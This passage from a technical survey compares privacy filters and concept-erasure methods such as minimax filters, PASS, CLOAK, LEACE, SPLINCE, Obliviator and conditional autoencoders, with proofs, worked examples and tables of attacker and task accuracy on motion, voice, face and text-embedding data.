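On faces, the linear minimax filter lowered the attacker's accuracy for gender almost to 50%. A minimax filter with a two-layer neural network preserved the most accuracy in detecting smiles. Whitehill and Movellan's filter came close to both, while private partial least squares did not hide gender well. The ranking of the closest methods is uncertain, because with only 100 test images an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

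On speech data, the neural filter performed best on both labels. It reduced speaker identification nearly to the chance level of 2%, compared with 40% to 50% for PCA and random projection. On motion data, the linear minimax filter performed best on both labels and reduced identification to close to 7%. Private partial least squares did nearly as well as the best filter in both cases.

PCA and random projection gave little protection on any of the data sets. Increasing the number of columns, K, raised the task accuracy and the attacker's accuracy by similar amounts, so choosing a different K did not improve the trade-off.

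All the attackers in these experiments were logistic regressions, the same type of classifier that Hamm used to train the minimax filters. The results therefore show that the filters work against the attacker they were designed for, but not how much a nonlinear attacker could learn. A nonlinear attacker could probably learn more, since DUCA, which uses the least-squares version of the same objective, left identity exposed to stronger attackers on the HAR data.

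### Neural filters and new attackers

Later methods for training neural filters usually update the filter and the attacker together in small steps, instead of fully retraining the attacker each round. In a popular variant, *gradient reversal*, both are parts of one network, and training flips the sign of the attacker's gradient before it reaches the filter.

Small steps are faster, but they let the filter exploit the weaknesses of one particular attacker. For a binary attribute such as sex, the filter could make men's records look like women's and vice versa. This would fool the simulated attacker every time, but a new attacker trained on the released data would learn the swap and always infer the attribute correctly. Some methods therefore train the filter to make the attacker uncertain rather than wrong.

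In Zhao and colleagues' experiments on census and face data, four methods protected the attribute best: Hamm's filter, Whitehill and Movellan's filter, gradient reversal, and a maximum-entropy method that tries to make the attacker uncertain. At high privacy weights, Hamm's filter and the maximum-entropy method lost much more task accuracy than the other two. Zhao and colleagues also found that a high privacy weight could make the maximum-entropy method's training unstable.

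Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested in *PASS* whether such filters withstand a new attacker. They trained six neural filters on the motion data that Malekzadeh and colleagues had collected from 24 people, with activity as the task and gender and identity as the sensitive attributes. They then ran labelled records through each finished filter and trained a new classifier of moderate size on the releases.

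| Filter | Activity | Gender, simulated attacker | Gender, new attacker | Identity, simulated attacker | Identity, new attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV | 91.0% | 62.8% | 82.8% | 11.7% | 37.5% |
| GAP | 90.3% | 57.0% | 83.3% | 4.7% | 48.1% |
| MSDA | 94.2% | 57.0% | 83.8% | 10.5% | 45.6% |
| BDQ | 92.9% | 64.5% | 79.9% | 10.3% | 31.9% |
| PPDAR | 94.5% | 56.9% | 83.9% | 6.1% | 48.3% |
| MaSS | 94.6% | 57.5% | 83.7% | 6.4% | 48.4% |
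| Always guessing the most common value | 46.6% | 57.0% | 57.0% | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Most of these filters look almost perfect against the simulated attacker, but the new attacker recognised gender in at least 80% of cases and identity in at least 32%. The filters still provided some protection, since accuracy on the original data was 98.0% for gender and 91.7% for identity. MSDA is the filter by Malekzadeh and colleagues, who trained their own attacker only on raw data. MaSS is an earlier method by several of the researchers who ran this test.

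Chen and colleagues trace the failure to the usual problem with estimating mutual information from a classifier's loss. If the simulated attacker assigns probabilities P_φ(s given z), the estimate is too low by

I(z; s) − I_φ(z; s) = average over z of KL(P(s given z) ‖ P_φ(s given z)) ≥ 0,

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Suppose that each release makes one gender 90% likely, and both genders are equally common. A simulated attacker who always answers 50:50 gives an estimate of 0 bits, but the true leakage is 0.53 bits. An adversarial filter can therefore lower the estimate without lowering the leakage. This does not prove that adversarial training must fail, only that the simulated attacker's failure is poor evidence of protection.

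Several simulated attackers may not be enough either. *TEMPER* (2026) retrained an existing filter for face embeddings that uses three attackers for gender and restarts them periodically. With the setting that leaked least, a logistic regression trained on the releases predicted gender with 52.1% balanced accuracy, close to chance, but a neural network reached 91.0%. For four ethnic groups, where chance is 25%, the figures were 28.3% and 71.9%. Testing only with logistic regression, as Hamm did, would have missed nearly all of this leakage.

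### Replacing records at random

PASS, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, does without a simulated attacker. (The face filter in the *TEMPER* test is also called PASS, but it is a different method.) It replaces each record with a real record drawn at random from a fixed set of 4,096 training records. A neural network computes a vector f(x) for the original, and each possible substitute x′ has a learned vector g(x′). The probability of choosing x′ is proportional to

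exp(cos(f(x), g(x′))/0.01),

where cos is the cosine similarity. A substitute whose similarity is 0.05 higher than another's is therefore about 150 times as likely to be chosen.

The aim is to minimise I(z; s) − κ_y I(z; y) − κ_x I(z; x), where κ_y and κ_x are weights (λ and μ in the paper). The last term preserves general features of the record that may be useful for other tasks. Chen and colleagues cannot compute this quantity accurately from small batches of data, so they minimise an upper bound on it. Apart from a constant, the bound for one sensitive attribute and one task is

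loss = −H(z given s) + κ_y log L · average of [−log P(y′ = y given x)] + κ_x H(z given x),

where y′ is the task label of the substitute and L is the number of task classes. The paper's main statement of the loss has minus signs before the last two terms, but its derivation requires plus signs.

The first term spreads the records of each attribute group over as many substitutes as possible. The second favours substitutes with the correct task label, and the third limits each individual record to a few substitutes. Together, they tend to map similar records from men and women to the same few substitutes.

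The first term also gives PASS a better theoretical basis than adversarial training. The leakage is H(z) − H(z given s), and with 4,096 possible releases H(z) is at most 12 bits. If H(z given s) is 11.9 bits, no attacker can learn more than 0.1 bits about s from the release. This is an upper bound on leakage, whereas a simulated attacker gives only a lower bound. But the upper bound applies to the population on which the owner measures the entropy, and new users' records may be distributed differently.

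Chen and colleagues tested PASS on motion readings, voice recordings and face images, again with newly trained attackers.

| Data | Task accuracy (original data) | Hidden attribute | Attacker, PASS | Attacker, six other filters | Most common value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | Activity: 96.8% (97.8%) | Gender | 57.0% | 79.9–83.9% | 57.0% |
| Motion | Activity: 96.8% (97.8%) | Identity | 4.6% | 31.9–48.4% | 5.3% |
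| Voice | Spoken digit: 96.7% (99.9%) | Gender | 79.9% | 82.6–97.5% | 80.0% |
| Faces | Smiling: 92.2% (92.9%) | Gender | 61.3% | 92.2–98.8% | 59.4% |

The attackers on PASS did no better than guessing in the first three rows and only slightly better on faces. On the motion data, they still did no better than guessing when the owner had half of the training data and the attacker had all of it. Because the releases are real records, a recipient could also use an existing classifier on them. One trained only on original motion data recognised the activity with 96.5% accuracy on the substituted records.

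An owner could achieve much the same result on the motion data by predicting the activity and sending a random stranger's record with that label, or simply the label. Chen and colleagues did not include this option among their baselines. PASS offers more only if the owner also wants to preserve other features, and preserving them creates risks. In the voice experiment, the standard setting of κ_x = 0.2 hid gender, but a classifier could still identify which of 60 people was speaking, with 49.8% accuracy. Lowering κ_x to 0.01 reduced this to 7.9% and raised the accuracy for digits to 99.7%. An owner who needs the data for only one task should therefore keep κ_x small.

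PASS cannot remove leakage that comes from the task label. In one experiment on faces, Chen and colleagues hid five attributes, including smiling, and preserved only high cheekbones. An attacker still detected smiling with 83.3% accuracy, compared with 50.8% for guessing. The owner must also retrain PASS whenever the list of attributes to hide changes.

The evidence that PASS works also comes from tests with trained attackers, so a stronger attacker might find leakage that these missed. No one seems to have tested the method independently.

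### Diffusion filters

The more recent *CLOAK* (Yang and Ardakanian, 2025) uses a diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise. It compresses sensor readings with one network, generates altered readings in the compressed space and expands them again. An encoding of the activity guides the generation, while a classifier for the sensitive attribute pushes the result away from the person's true class. The owner can adjust the strength of both influences without retraining the diffusion model. Hiding a different attribute requires only a new classifier, which avoids one of the drawbacks of PASS.

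For a binary attribute, however, pushing data away from the true class pushes it towards the other one. If the filter reversed the apparent gender every time, an attacker retrained on filtered data could reverse it back. Most of Yang and Ardakanian's tests cannot detect this problem because their attackers were trained only on raw data.

Yang and Ardakanian retrained attackers in one case, on the motion data from 24 people. A convolutional network then predicted gender with 54.0% accuracy and a larger transformer network with 57.0%. Chen and colleagues report that always guessing the more common gender would also be right 57.0% of the time. Accuracy on activity was 97.2%, compared with 97.5% on raw data. This is a good result, but both attackers had difficulty learning even their own training data, so a better-trained attacker might do better. Yang and Ardakanian did not compare their filter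 with PASS.

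## Erasing the directions that carry the attribute

RUCA releases a few numbers chosen for one known task. An owner who wants to support several tasks, or does not yet know the task, needs a release that keeps most of the record and removes only the sensitive attribute s. Researchers call this *concept erasure*. It requires labels for s but usually not the task label y.

### Desensitised RDCA

In *Desensitized RDCA Subspaces for Compressive Privacy in Machine Learning*, Filipowicz, Chanyaswad and Kung (2017) applied ridge discriminant component analysis (RDCA), which is DCA with a small stabilising term, to the sensitive attribute instead of the task. They discarded the directions that separate the attribute classes and released all the others. For 19 people in the HAR motion data, 18 directions separate the class averages, so the release keeps 543 of 561 dimensions.

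They also tested the method on 640 small photographs of 20 faces. They trained an SVM for each label, before and after the erasure.

| Data | Task accuracy, before and after | Attacker's accuracy, before and after | Attacker's chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | Activity: 97.6%, 92.5% | Identity: 69.7%, 7.0% | 5.3% |
| Faces | Pose: 83.3%, 83.3% | Sunglasses: 86.0%, 50.5% | 50% |
| Faces | Sunglasses: 86.0%, 86.0% | Pose: 83.3%, 25.0% | 25% |

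The face data are an easy case because each person appears once in every combination of pose, expression and sunglasses. The two labels are therefore unrelated, and hiding one need not harm the other. The motion result is more surprising, because RUCA left identification at 21% while releasing only five numbers. The difference may come from the attackers' classifiers. Al and colleagues used an SVM that can draw curved boundaries, whereas Filipowicz and colleagues do not name their kernel. By design, a linear SVM would do little better than chance here.

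The third data set consists of 1,593 handwritten digits. In one experiment the recipient had to recognise the digits 0 to 4 and the attacker the digits 5 to 9, and each treated the other's digits as a single class, "the rest". After the erasure, the attacker recognised 0.00% of each private digit, but Filipowicz and colleagues explain that this was because the attacker's classifier put almost everything into "the rest". The recipient's classifier, using the same release, correctly put 92% of the private digits into its own "rest" class. An attacker could use that classifier to find the private digits and then guess one of the five at random, which would be right for about 18% of them. The experiment also does not show whether an attacker who knows that a digit is between 5 and 9 could tell which one it is.

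### Equal averages and linear guardedness

In each direction that desensitised RDCA releases, all attribute classes have the same average. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a release meets this condition exactly when it has *linear guardedness*, meaning that no linear predictor of s has a lower average loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. (A loss is convex if its graph never bends downwards, as with squared error and cross-entropy.)

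The proof is short when the attribute s is binary. Let p be the share of people with s = 1, let m₁ and m₀ be the average releases for the groups with s = 1 and s = 0, and let a linear predictor give each release z the score η = b + wᵀz.

*Equal averages imply guardedness.* If m₁ = m₀ = m, the average score is b + wᵀm in both groups. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex loss over a group is at least the loss from giving everyone in the group its average score. Since both groups have the same average score, the predictor can do no better than guessing that constant for everyone.

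*Guardedness implies equal averages.* Take the cross-entropy loss, which is log(1 + e^η) − sη for one record. Its derivative with respect to η is 1/(1 + e^(−η)) − s. The best constant guess predicts the probability p for everyone. Starting from this guess, with w = 0, the gradient of the average loss with respect to w is

average of (p − s)z = −p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀).

If the averages differ, this gradient is not zero, and moving w slightly in the direction m₁ − m₀ lowers the loss. Some linear predictor therefore has a lower loss than the constant guess.

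The quantity p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) is also the covariance between z and s, so an owner can check for guardedness by testing whether it is zero.

The guarantee has two gaps even against linear attackers. First, accuracy is not a convex loss, so an attacker can still identify the group with a single threshold, as in the earlier example with releases of 0, 1 and −9. Second, as He and colleagues point out, the averages are equal on the data used to fit the eraser but may differ on new records.

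### LEACE step by step

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP, 2020), an early method for embeddings, trains a linear classifier for s, removes the directions it uses, and repeats until linear classifiers can no longer predict s. This repetition does a lot of damage to the embeddings. Belrose and colleagues used INLP to hide 18 parts of speech in embeddings from the language model BERT. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by guessing.

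Their own method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), removed 17. The four phone records from the first example can illustrate its four steps. The attribute is whether the wearer is heavy.

1. Whiten the data. The records become (−1, −1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1).
2. Compute the covariance of each whitened feature with s. It is 0 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second, so the direction to remove is (0, 1).
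3. Remove the component along this direction. This leaves (−1, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (1, 0).
4. Undo the whitening, by multiplying by Σ^(1/2) = [2 1; 1 2] and adding the mean (4, 4). Both walkers become (2, 3) and both joggers (6, 5).

For a binary attribute, the steps combine into one formula, where c is the covariance of x with s:

z = x − c · cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c).

The whitening keeps the change small. In the example, LEACE moves every record by a squared distance of 5. Deleting each record's component along c without whitening would also equalise the averages, but it would move the records by an average squared distance of 8.2. Belrose and colleagues prove that no other affine transform (a linear map plus a constant) achieves guardedness with a smaller average squared change, however the owner weights the features when measuring distance.

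The owner needs s only to fit LEACE and can then apply it to records whose attribute is unknown. If the owner knows s for every record, an even smaller edit is enough. The owner can shift each group so that its average equals the overall average.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on Bias in Bios, a collection of online biographies with labels for gender and 28 professions. After erasure, a logistic regression on BERT embeddings predicted gender no better than guessing. Accuracy in predicting profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, or to 78.1% when they refitted the classifier.

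Desensitised RDCA and LEACE remove the same directions, so their outputs contain the same information and a linear map converts one into the other. LEACE's output has the practical advantage of staying close to the original record, in the original features, so a recipient's existing model may still work on it.

### RUCA with an unlimited privacy weight

Belrose and colleagues also show that a linear release z = Rx + b has guardedness if and only if R maps the covariance between x and s to zero. Each row of R must therefore be orthogonal to the differences between the class averages. Among the matrices that meet this condition, LEACE chooses the one that changes the data least.

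RUCA's attribute scatter S_BP is built from the same differences, so the vectors w allowed as rows of R are exactly those with S_BP w = 0, which means their attribute share q is 0. As the privacy weight ρp grows, RUCA's score t/(1 + ρp q) shrinks to zero for every other direction. In the limit, RUCA therefore selects the allowed direction with the largest task share t, provided at least one allowed direction has t > 0.

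An owner could get the same result by applying LEACE and then DCA, because DCA would search the same directions by the same criterion. In the two-feature example used for RUCA, the attribute averages were ±(0.7, 0) and the task averages ±(0.8, 0.4). LEACE deletes the first feature, and DCA then releases the second, which has a task share of 0.16. RUCA gave the same result with an infinite weight.

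### SPLINCE: keeping the covariance with the task

LEACE does not use y, so it can shrink the directions that matter for predicting it. In the two-feature example, it turns a record (x₁, x₂) into (0, x₂), and the average for y = 1 moves from (0.8, 0.4) to (0, 0.4). *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proposes SPLINCE, which prevents this. SPLINCE keeps LEACE's condition and also requires the release to have the same covariance with y as the original data. Among the transforms that meet both conditions, it uses the one that changes the data least.

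In the example, SPLINCE releases (2x₂, x₂). For y = 1, the averages of the two coordinates are 2 · 0.4 = 0.8 and 0.4, the same as in the original data.

Both conditions can be met unless some direction of covariance with y is also a direction of covariance with s. For two binary labels, the difference between the task averages must not be parallel to the difference between the attribute averages. If the two are parallel, every release with linear guardedness loses all linear information about y. If they are nearly parallel, SPLINCE can still be used, but it must stretch the remaining data to restore the covariance with y, which also stretches the noise. In the example, the total variance is 1 with LEACE and 5 with SPLINCE.

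Both releases depend only on x₂, so SPLINCE has restored the covariance without restoring any information. Holstege and colleagues prove that when two projections remove the same directions, a linear map can convert either release into the other, so a recipient who trains a new linear model without regularisation gets identical predictions from both, provided the loss has a unique minimum. An attacker can use the same conversion, so SPLINCE and LEACE also leak the same amount.

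The choice can matter in two situations:

- **The recipient retrains with regularisation.** A penalty on large weights favours features with large values. To compute the score x₂, a model needs a weight of 1 on LEACE's second feature, and the sum of its squared weights is 1. On SPLINCE's release it can use the weights (0.4, 0.2), whose squares sum to only 0.2. With one useful direction, the recipient could get the same effect from a weaker penalty. With hundreds, SPLINCE makes the task directions cheaper relative to the others.
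- **The recipient does not retrain.** Suppose that an existing model has the weights (0.8, 0.4). Its average score for y = 1 is 0.8 on the original data, 0.16 after LEACE and 0.8 again after SPLINCE.

Holstege and colleagues tested the first situation by hiding gender while predicting whether a biography was a professor's, and by hiding the language of online comments while predicting whether they were toxic. They varied how strongly the hidden and predicted labels were associated in the training data, then tested on data where the two were not associated. The stronger the association in training, the more SPLINCE outperformed LEACE in both overall accuracy and accuracy for the worst-classified group.

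For the second situation, they edited the last layer of three Llama language models without retraining them. The models had to continue sentences about people in various professions. They wanted to remove stereotypes (plumbers are men) but keep facts (a waiter is a man, a waitress is a woman). In the original Llama 2 7B, each additional unit on a scale of factual maleness multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.7. LEACE lowered this factor to 12.1 and SPLINCE raised it to 24.3, while both nearly eliminated the effect of stereotypes. In Llama 3 8B, the factor was 19.0 originally, 7.7 after LEACE and 13.4 after SPLINCE.

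These figures show that preserving a covariance does not preserve a model's behaviour, since SPLINCE overshot in one model and undershot in another. Holstege and colleagues have no theory that predicts when SPLINCE will beat LEACE, and they report that it sometimes fails in a network's middle layers. SPLINCE is still a sensible choice for an owner releasing data to a recipient who already has a linear classifier. If the recipient will train a new classifier, LEACE is simpler and usually about as good.

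### What equal averages leave behind

Suppose a released feature follows a normal distribution with mean 0 in both groups and a standard deviation of 1 for people with s = 0 and 3 for people with s = 1. Its covariance with s is zero, so LEACE leaves it unchanged. An attacker who guesses s = 1 whenever the feature is more than 1.57 away from zero is right for 88% of people with s = 0 and 60% of people with s = 1. If the groups are equally large, the attacker's overall accuracy is 74%.

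Squaring the feature would expose the difference to a linear classifier, because the average square is 1 in one group and 9 in the other. One remedy is to compute many nonlinear features of the record and then apply a linear eraser to them. Several methods do this with kernels. But Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this only stops attackers who use linear classifiers on the new features. An attacker can apply another nonlinear function to the output. To stop every attacker, the owner has to make the whole distribution of the release the same in each group.

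### Density matching

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, propose LEOPARD, which projects an embedding orthogonally onto r dimensions. It chooses these dimensions by gradient descent to minimize the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the groups. With the Gaussian kernels they use, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Al, Yagli and Kung used the same measure for a projection that serves one task, but LEOPARD does not use the task label y. It is meant to keep the data useful for unknown tasks by keeping r large and leaving distances within the retained dimensions unchanged.

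In practice, LEOPARD had trouble removing strong differences in averages. Saillenfest and Lemberger therefore added a "cascaded" version that first applies a variant of LEACE, which worked better at every r they compared.

Keeping fewer dimensions hides the attribute better but lowers accuracy on the intended task. On Bias in Bios, a neural network identified gender from the original 768-dimensional BERT embeddings with 99.4% accuracy. With 150 dimensions left, it reached 55.9%, compared with 53.5% for always guessing the more common gender, while accuracy for profession fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. With 50 dimensions left, accuracy was 54.1% for both gender and profession.

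Erasure can also be measured by *minimum description length*, the number of bits an attacker needs to encode the labels with the help of the release. Higher values mean less usable information. By this measure, FaRM, an older neural eraser, erased more than LEOPARD with 150 dimensions (237 kilobits versus 192), although the attacker was more accurate on FaRM's output (58.8%).

A linear projection can only remove whole directions, so if the attribute is spread over many dimensions, it has to delete them all. This happened with DIAL, a collection of tweets labelled for sentiment and for dialect (African-American or Standard American English), with dialect serving as a stand-in for race. After the projection had removed all but 15 of the 300 dimensions, the attacker still predicted dialect with 57.2% accuracy, where chance is 50%, and sentiment accuracy had fallen from 75.8% to 70.2%. FaRM did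 better on both, with 53.7% for dialect and 73.9% for sentiment.

### Obliviator

Akbari and colleagues use a neural network instead of a projection. Their measure of dependence is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up the squared covariances between s and a large, usually infinite, set of nonlinear features of z. For a binary attribute, it is the MMD in another form:

HSIC(z, s) = constant · p²(1 − p)² · MMD².

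The factor p(1 − p) appears for the same reason as in the proof of guardedness, with the averages of the nonlinear features in place of m₁ and m₀. For binary attributes, Obliviator and density matching therefore aim to reduce the same quantity to zero, and differ mainly in the transform and how it is trained.

Obliviator works in rounds, each with two steps:

1. Train a network to minimise HSIC(z, s) minus a weighted sum of HSIC between z and the original record, the input to this round and, if available, the task label y.
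2. Find nonlinear functions of z that have zero covariance with s and correlate as strongly as possible with the things to preserve. Their values become the input to the next round.

The second step amounts to a generalised eigenvalue problem and is a nonlinear method related to desensitised RDCA. It is meant to bring out useful information that the network might otherwise discard while removing s.

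The tests judged each method by the most accurate of several nonlinear attackers. Obliviator reduced attackers' accuracy to near chance on Bias in Bios and on two versions of DIAL. On embeddings fine-tuned for the task, the best of the older methods left attackers' accuracy 12 to 14 points above chance. Using y during erasure preserved more task accuracy, especially for tasks with two classes.

The loss in task accuracy depended on the model that produced the embeddings. With embeddings from a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, and with y available, hiding gender lowered the accuracy for profession only mildly. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off reflects how a particular model entangles the two labels, and not necessarily a link in the real world. This can only be part of the explanation, because the bound e₀ + e₁ ≥ |a| applies to any model. In another of their experiments,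 the trade-off became worse when they changed the sample so that 80% of happy tweets but only 20% of sad ones were in African-American English. They attribute this to biased estimates of the HSIC. But the association in that sample is 0.6, so by the bound, any release that completely hides the dialect there must have group error rates that add up to at least 0.6.

### How much a perfect eraser can keep

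Obliviator tries to preserve information by keeping the HSIC between z and x high. A high HSIC means that z and x are strongly related as measured by one kernel, but z may still contain less information about x than it could. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* gives a better target by showing that a release independent of s can contain at most H(x given s) bits of information about x. A release reaches this limit if and only if someone who knows both z and s can reconstruct x.

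The paper treats the limit as reachable only if the groups have the same probabilities up to relabelling, for example if each group has two records with probability 50% each. This is too pessimistic if the release is allowed to be random and to have more possible values than each group has records. Suppose people with s = 1 have record A or B, with probability 50% each, and people with s = 0 have record C (70%) or D (30%).

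| Record | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (s = 1) | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| B (s = 1) | 0 | 20% | 30% |
| C (s = 0) | 50% | 20% | 0 |
| D (s = 0) | 0 | 0 | 30% |

The percentages are shares of each group. Releases 1, 2 and 3 occur in the proportions 50:20:30 in both groups, so z reveals nothing about s. Within each group, each release comes from only one record, so the release keeps all of H(x given s), which is 0.94 bits if the groups are equally large.

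For real embeddings, the probabilities are unknown, so the paper's erasers have to estimate them from a sample. These erasers leaked less than LEACE, FaRM and others when hiding gender in word embeddings and religion in embeddings of online comments. But the comment embeddings have 3,072 dimensions, and estimating a distribution in so many dimensions is unreliable.

### The conditional autoencoder

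Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, aim at the same limit without estimating any probabilities. They train two networks together. An encoder e turns the record into the release z = e(x), and a decoder d tries to reconstruct the record from z and s. The loss is

average of ‖x − d(e(x), s)‖² + λ · HSIC(e(x), s),

where λ sets the strength of the erasure. Because the decoder receives s separately, the encoder gains nothing by storing it in z. Everything else in the record is worth keeping, since the decoder needs it. The method does not use y.

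Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of s, even a nonlinear attacker can learn nothing about s, and no other deterministic release that hides s keeps more information about x. The theorem assumes that each record is a one-to-one function of s and other content independent of s. This implies that the groups have the same probabilities up to relabelling, because a deterministic encoder cannot split a record between several releases as in the table above. In simulations, small violations of the assumption caused only small losses.

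The theorem describes an ideal result that training may not reach. Simai and colleagues give a second guarantee for imperfect reconstruction, but it covers only how much of the other content survives. A low reconstruction error is not evidence of privacy, because an encoder that copied the whole record would have zero error.

Nor can preserving all the other content allow perfect prediction of y if y and s are associated.

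### Guarantees and measured costs

| Method | Guarantee | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE, SPLINCE | No linear predictor beats a constant guess, for convex losses | Only the averages must match; exact on the fitting data |
| Density matching | No attacker learns anything about s | MMD is zero for the whole population |
| Obliviator | The same | HSIC is zero for the whole population |
| Conditional autoencoder | The same, and the release keeps as much of x as possible | HSIC is zero, reconstruction is perfect, and the other content is independent of s |

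LEACE's condition is the only one an owner can meet by calculation. The nonlinear methods minimise an estimate from a sample, and neither the training nor the estimate is exact. Akbari and colleagues assume that any dependence between z and s is smooth, because a finite sample could not reveal it otherwise. Belrose and colleagues give an extreme counterexample in which a record contains the attribute in encrypted form, which no practical test would detect. They conjecture that an owner cannot feasibly protect against all nonlinear attackers without destroying the data, unless the owner knows in detail how the data arose. Embeddings are unlikely to contain encrypted attributes, but the example shows why a low HSIC on a sample does not prove that z and s are independent.

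Several papers used nonlinear attackers to measure the trade-off between hiding the attribute and keeping the data useful, on the BERT embeddings of the Bias in Bios dataset. The figures for Obliviator and the autoencoder are approximate.

| Release | Gender (attacker) | Profession | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | 99.4% | 80.0% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
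| Density matching, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| Obliviator without y | 56% | 56% | Simai and colleagues |
| Obliviator with y | 56% | 61% | Simai and colleagues |
| Conditional autoencoder | 56% | 74% | Simai and colleagues |
| Always guessing the most common value | 53.5% | 33.5% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |

The two groups each trained their own attackers, so density matching's apparent lead over Obliviator may not be real. The autoencoder's 13-point lead over Obliviator is large and comes from a single comparison. The autoencoder also led on embeddings from other models. With DeepSeek's embeddings, when gender accuracy was about 57%, profession accuracy was 76% for the autoencoder and between 50% and 70% for Obliviator. On one version of DIAL, however, the autoencoder only matched the variant of Obliviator that uses y.

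Some of the results show only partial erasure. With embeddings from a Llama model, the autoencoder kept 81% accuracy in predicting profession, but the attacker still identified gender in 63% of cases, almost ten points better than always guessing the most common gender.

On BERT, linear protection lowers accuracy for profession by one or two points, while the best nonlinear result comes with a loss of about six. An owner who expects attackers to use neural networks should accept the larger loss, because LEACE does not guarantee protection against them. Simai and colleagues both developed and tested the autoencoder, so the owner should train new attackers on the finished release before relying on the reported figures.

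## Erasing only what the task label does not reveal

The erasers described so far have a global target. They aim to make s unpredictable across the whole population, without taking task labels into account. But an owner who agrees to reveal y already accepts that recipients can infer something about s from it. He and colleagues show that, if y and s are associated, a global target can reduce task accuracy by hiding what the label reveals anyway, and can leave conditional leakage among people with the same label.

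### Both failures in one example

In the earlier example with a = 0.4, y = 1 for 70% of people with s = 1 and 30% of people with s = 0. We now give each person a record with two features. The first, x₁, is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 2 for people with y = 1 and 0 for everyone else. The second, x₂, equals s.

LEACE, the linear eraser from the last section, has to equalise the averages for s = 0 and s = 1. Deleting x₂ is not enough, because x₁ averages 1.4 for people with s = 1 and 0.6 for people with s = 0. This difference comes entirely from the association between the two labels. Apart from rescaled versions, the only weighted sum with equal averages is x₁ − 0.8x₂, so a LEACE release contains only this sum.

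| People | y | s | Average x₁ | Average x₁ − 0.8x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 30 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 70 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |

The sum averages 0.6 in both attribute groups, and ranking people by it predicts s with an AUROC of only 0.52. But among people with the same task label, the sum is 0.8 lower for those with s = 1, so an attacker who knows y can predict s with a conditional AUROC of 0.71. The task has also become harder, because the two largest groups, in the first and last rows, were 2 apart in x₁ and are only 1.2 apart in the sum.

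Releasing x₁ alone would avoid both problems. It reveals nothing about s beyond what y already reveals, so its conditional AUROC is 0.5, and the task classes stay 2 apart.

### Why the two targets conflict

The law of total covariance splits the covariance between the record and s into a part within the task labels and a part between them:

Cov(x, s) = (1 − π) c₀ + π c₁ + π(1 − π)(r₁ − r₀)(μ₁ − μ₀).

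Here π is the share of people with y = 1. Among people with y = 0, c₀ is the covariance between the record and s, r₀ is the share with s = 1, and μ₀ is the average record. The symbols c₁, r₁ and μ₁ are the same quantities for y = 1. The last term exists only because y is related to both the record and s.

The equation also holds for the release z, and linear guardedness makes its left side zero. If y and s are associated and z still has different averages for the two task classes, then r₁ differs from r₀ and μ₁ differs from μ₀, so the last term is not zero. The first two terms must cancel it, so at least one of c₀ and c₁ is not zero, which means that s is linearly predictable among people with the same label. In the example, the last term for the sum x₁ − 0.8x₂ is 0.5 · 0.5 · 0.4 · 1.68 = 0.168, and c₀ and c₁ are both −0.168.

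This argument does not depend on how the eraser works. SPLINCE, which Holstege and colleagues designed to preserve the covariance with y, therefore always leaves conditional leakage when y and s are associated. The same conflict applies to nonlinear erasers. A proof by He and colleagues shows that if z is independent of s but contains any information about a y associated with s, z must reveal something about s to anyone who knows y. The autoencoder by Simai and colleagues would have this leakage even if it were perfectly trained, as long as its release were useful for predicting such a y.

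LEACE can leave conditional leakage even if y and s are unrelated, because it removes only one direction for a binary attribute. Suppose half the people have y = 0 and half have y = 1. Having s = 1 raises the first feature by 1 among people with y = 0, and the second feature by 1 among people with y = 1. LEACE removes the direction of the average shift, (1, 1), but leaves the first feature minus the second unchanged. That difference is still 1 higher for people with s = 1 when y = 0, and 1 lower when y = 1.

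### Estimating the cost beforehand

He and colleagues also derive a formula for how much worse a recipient's linear classifier performs after global erasure. They assume that the classifier's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in each of the four combinations of y and s. Let Δ be the difference, in standard deviations, between the average scores for y = 1 and y = 0 among people with the same s. To give both attribute groups the same average score, the eraser has to lower the scores of people with s = 1 by aΔ relative to people with s = 0 and the same task label.

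The task AUROC compares a person with y = 1 to a person with y = 0, and the effect of the shift depends on the two people's attributes. In the table, a is positive and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

| Pair compared | AUROC | With a = 0.4 and Δ = 2 | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have the same s | Φ(Δ/√2) | 0.921 | 42% |
| Follows the association (y = s = 1 against y = s = 0) | Φ((1 − a)Δ/√2) | 0.802 | 49% |
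| Reverse (y = 1, s = 0 against y = 0, s = 1) | Φ((1 + a)Δ/√2) | 0.976 | 9% |

Without the shift, all three values would be 0.921. With it, the overall task AUROC is 0.868. The value for the reverse pairs rises by 0.055, but the value for the pairs that follow the association falls by 0.119, and there are more than five times as many of those pairs. Pairs that follow the association always outnumber the reverse pairs, because their share is larger by r₁ − r₀, which is positive whenever a is positive.

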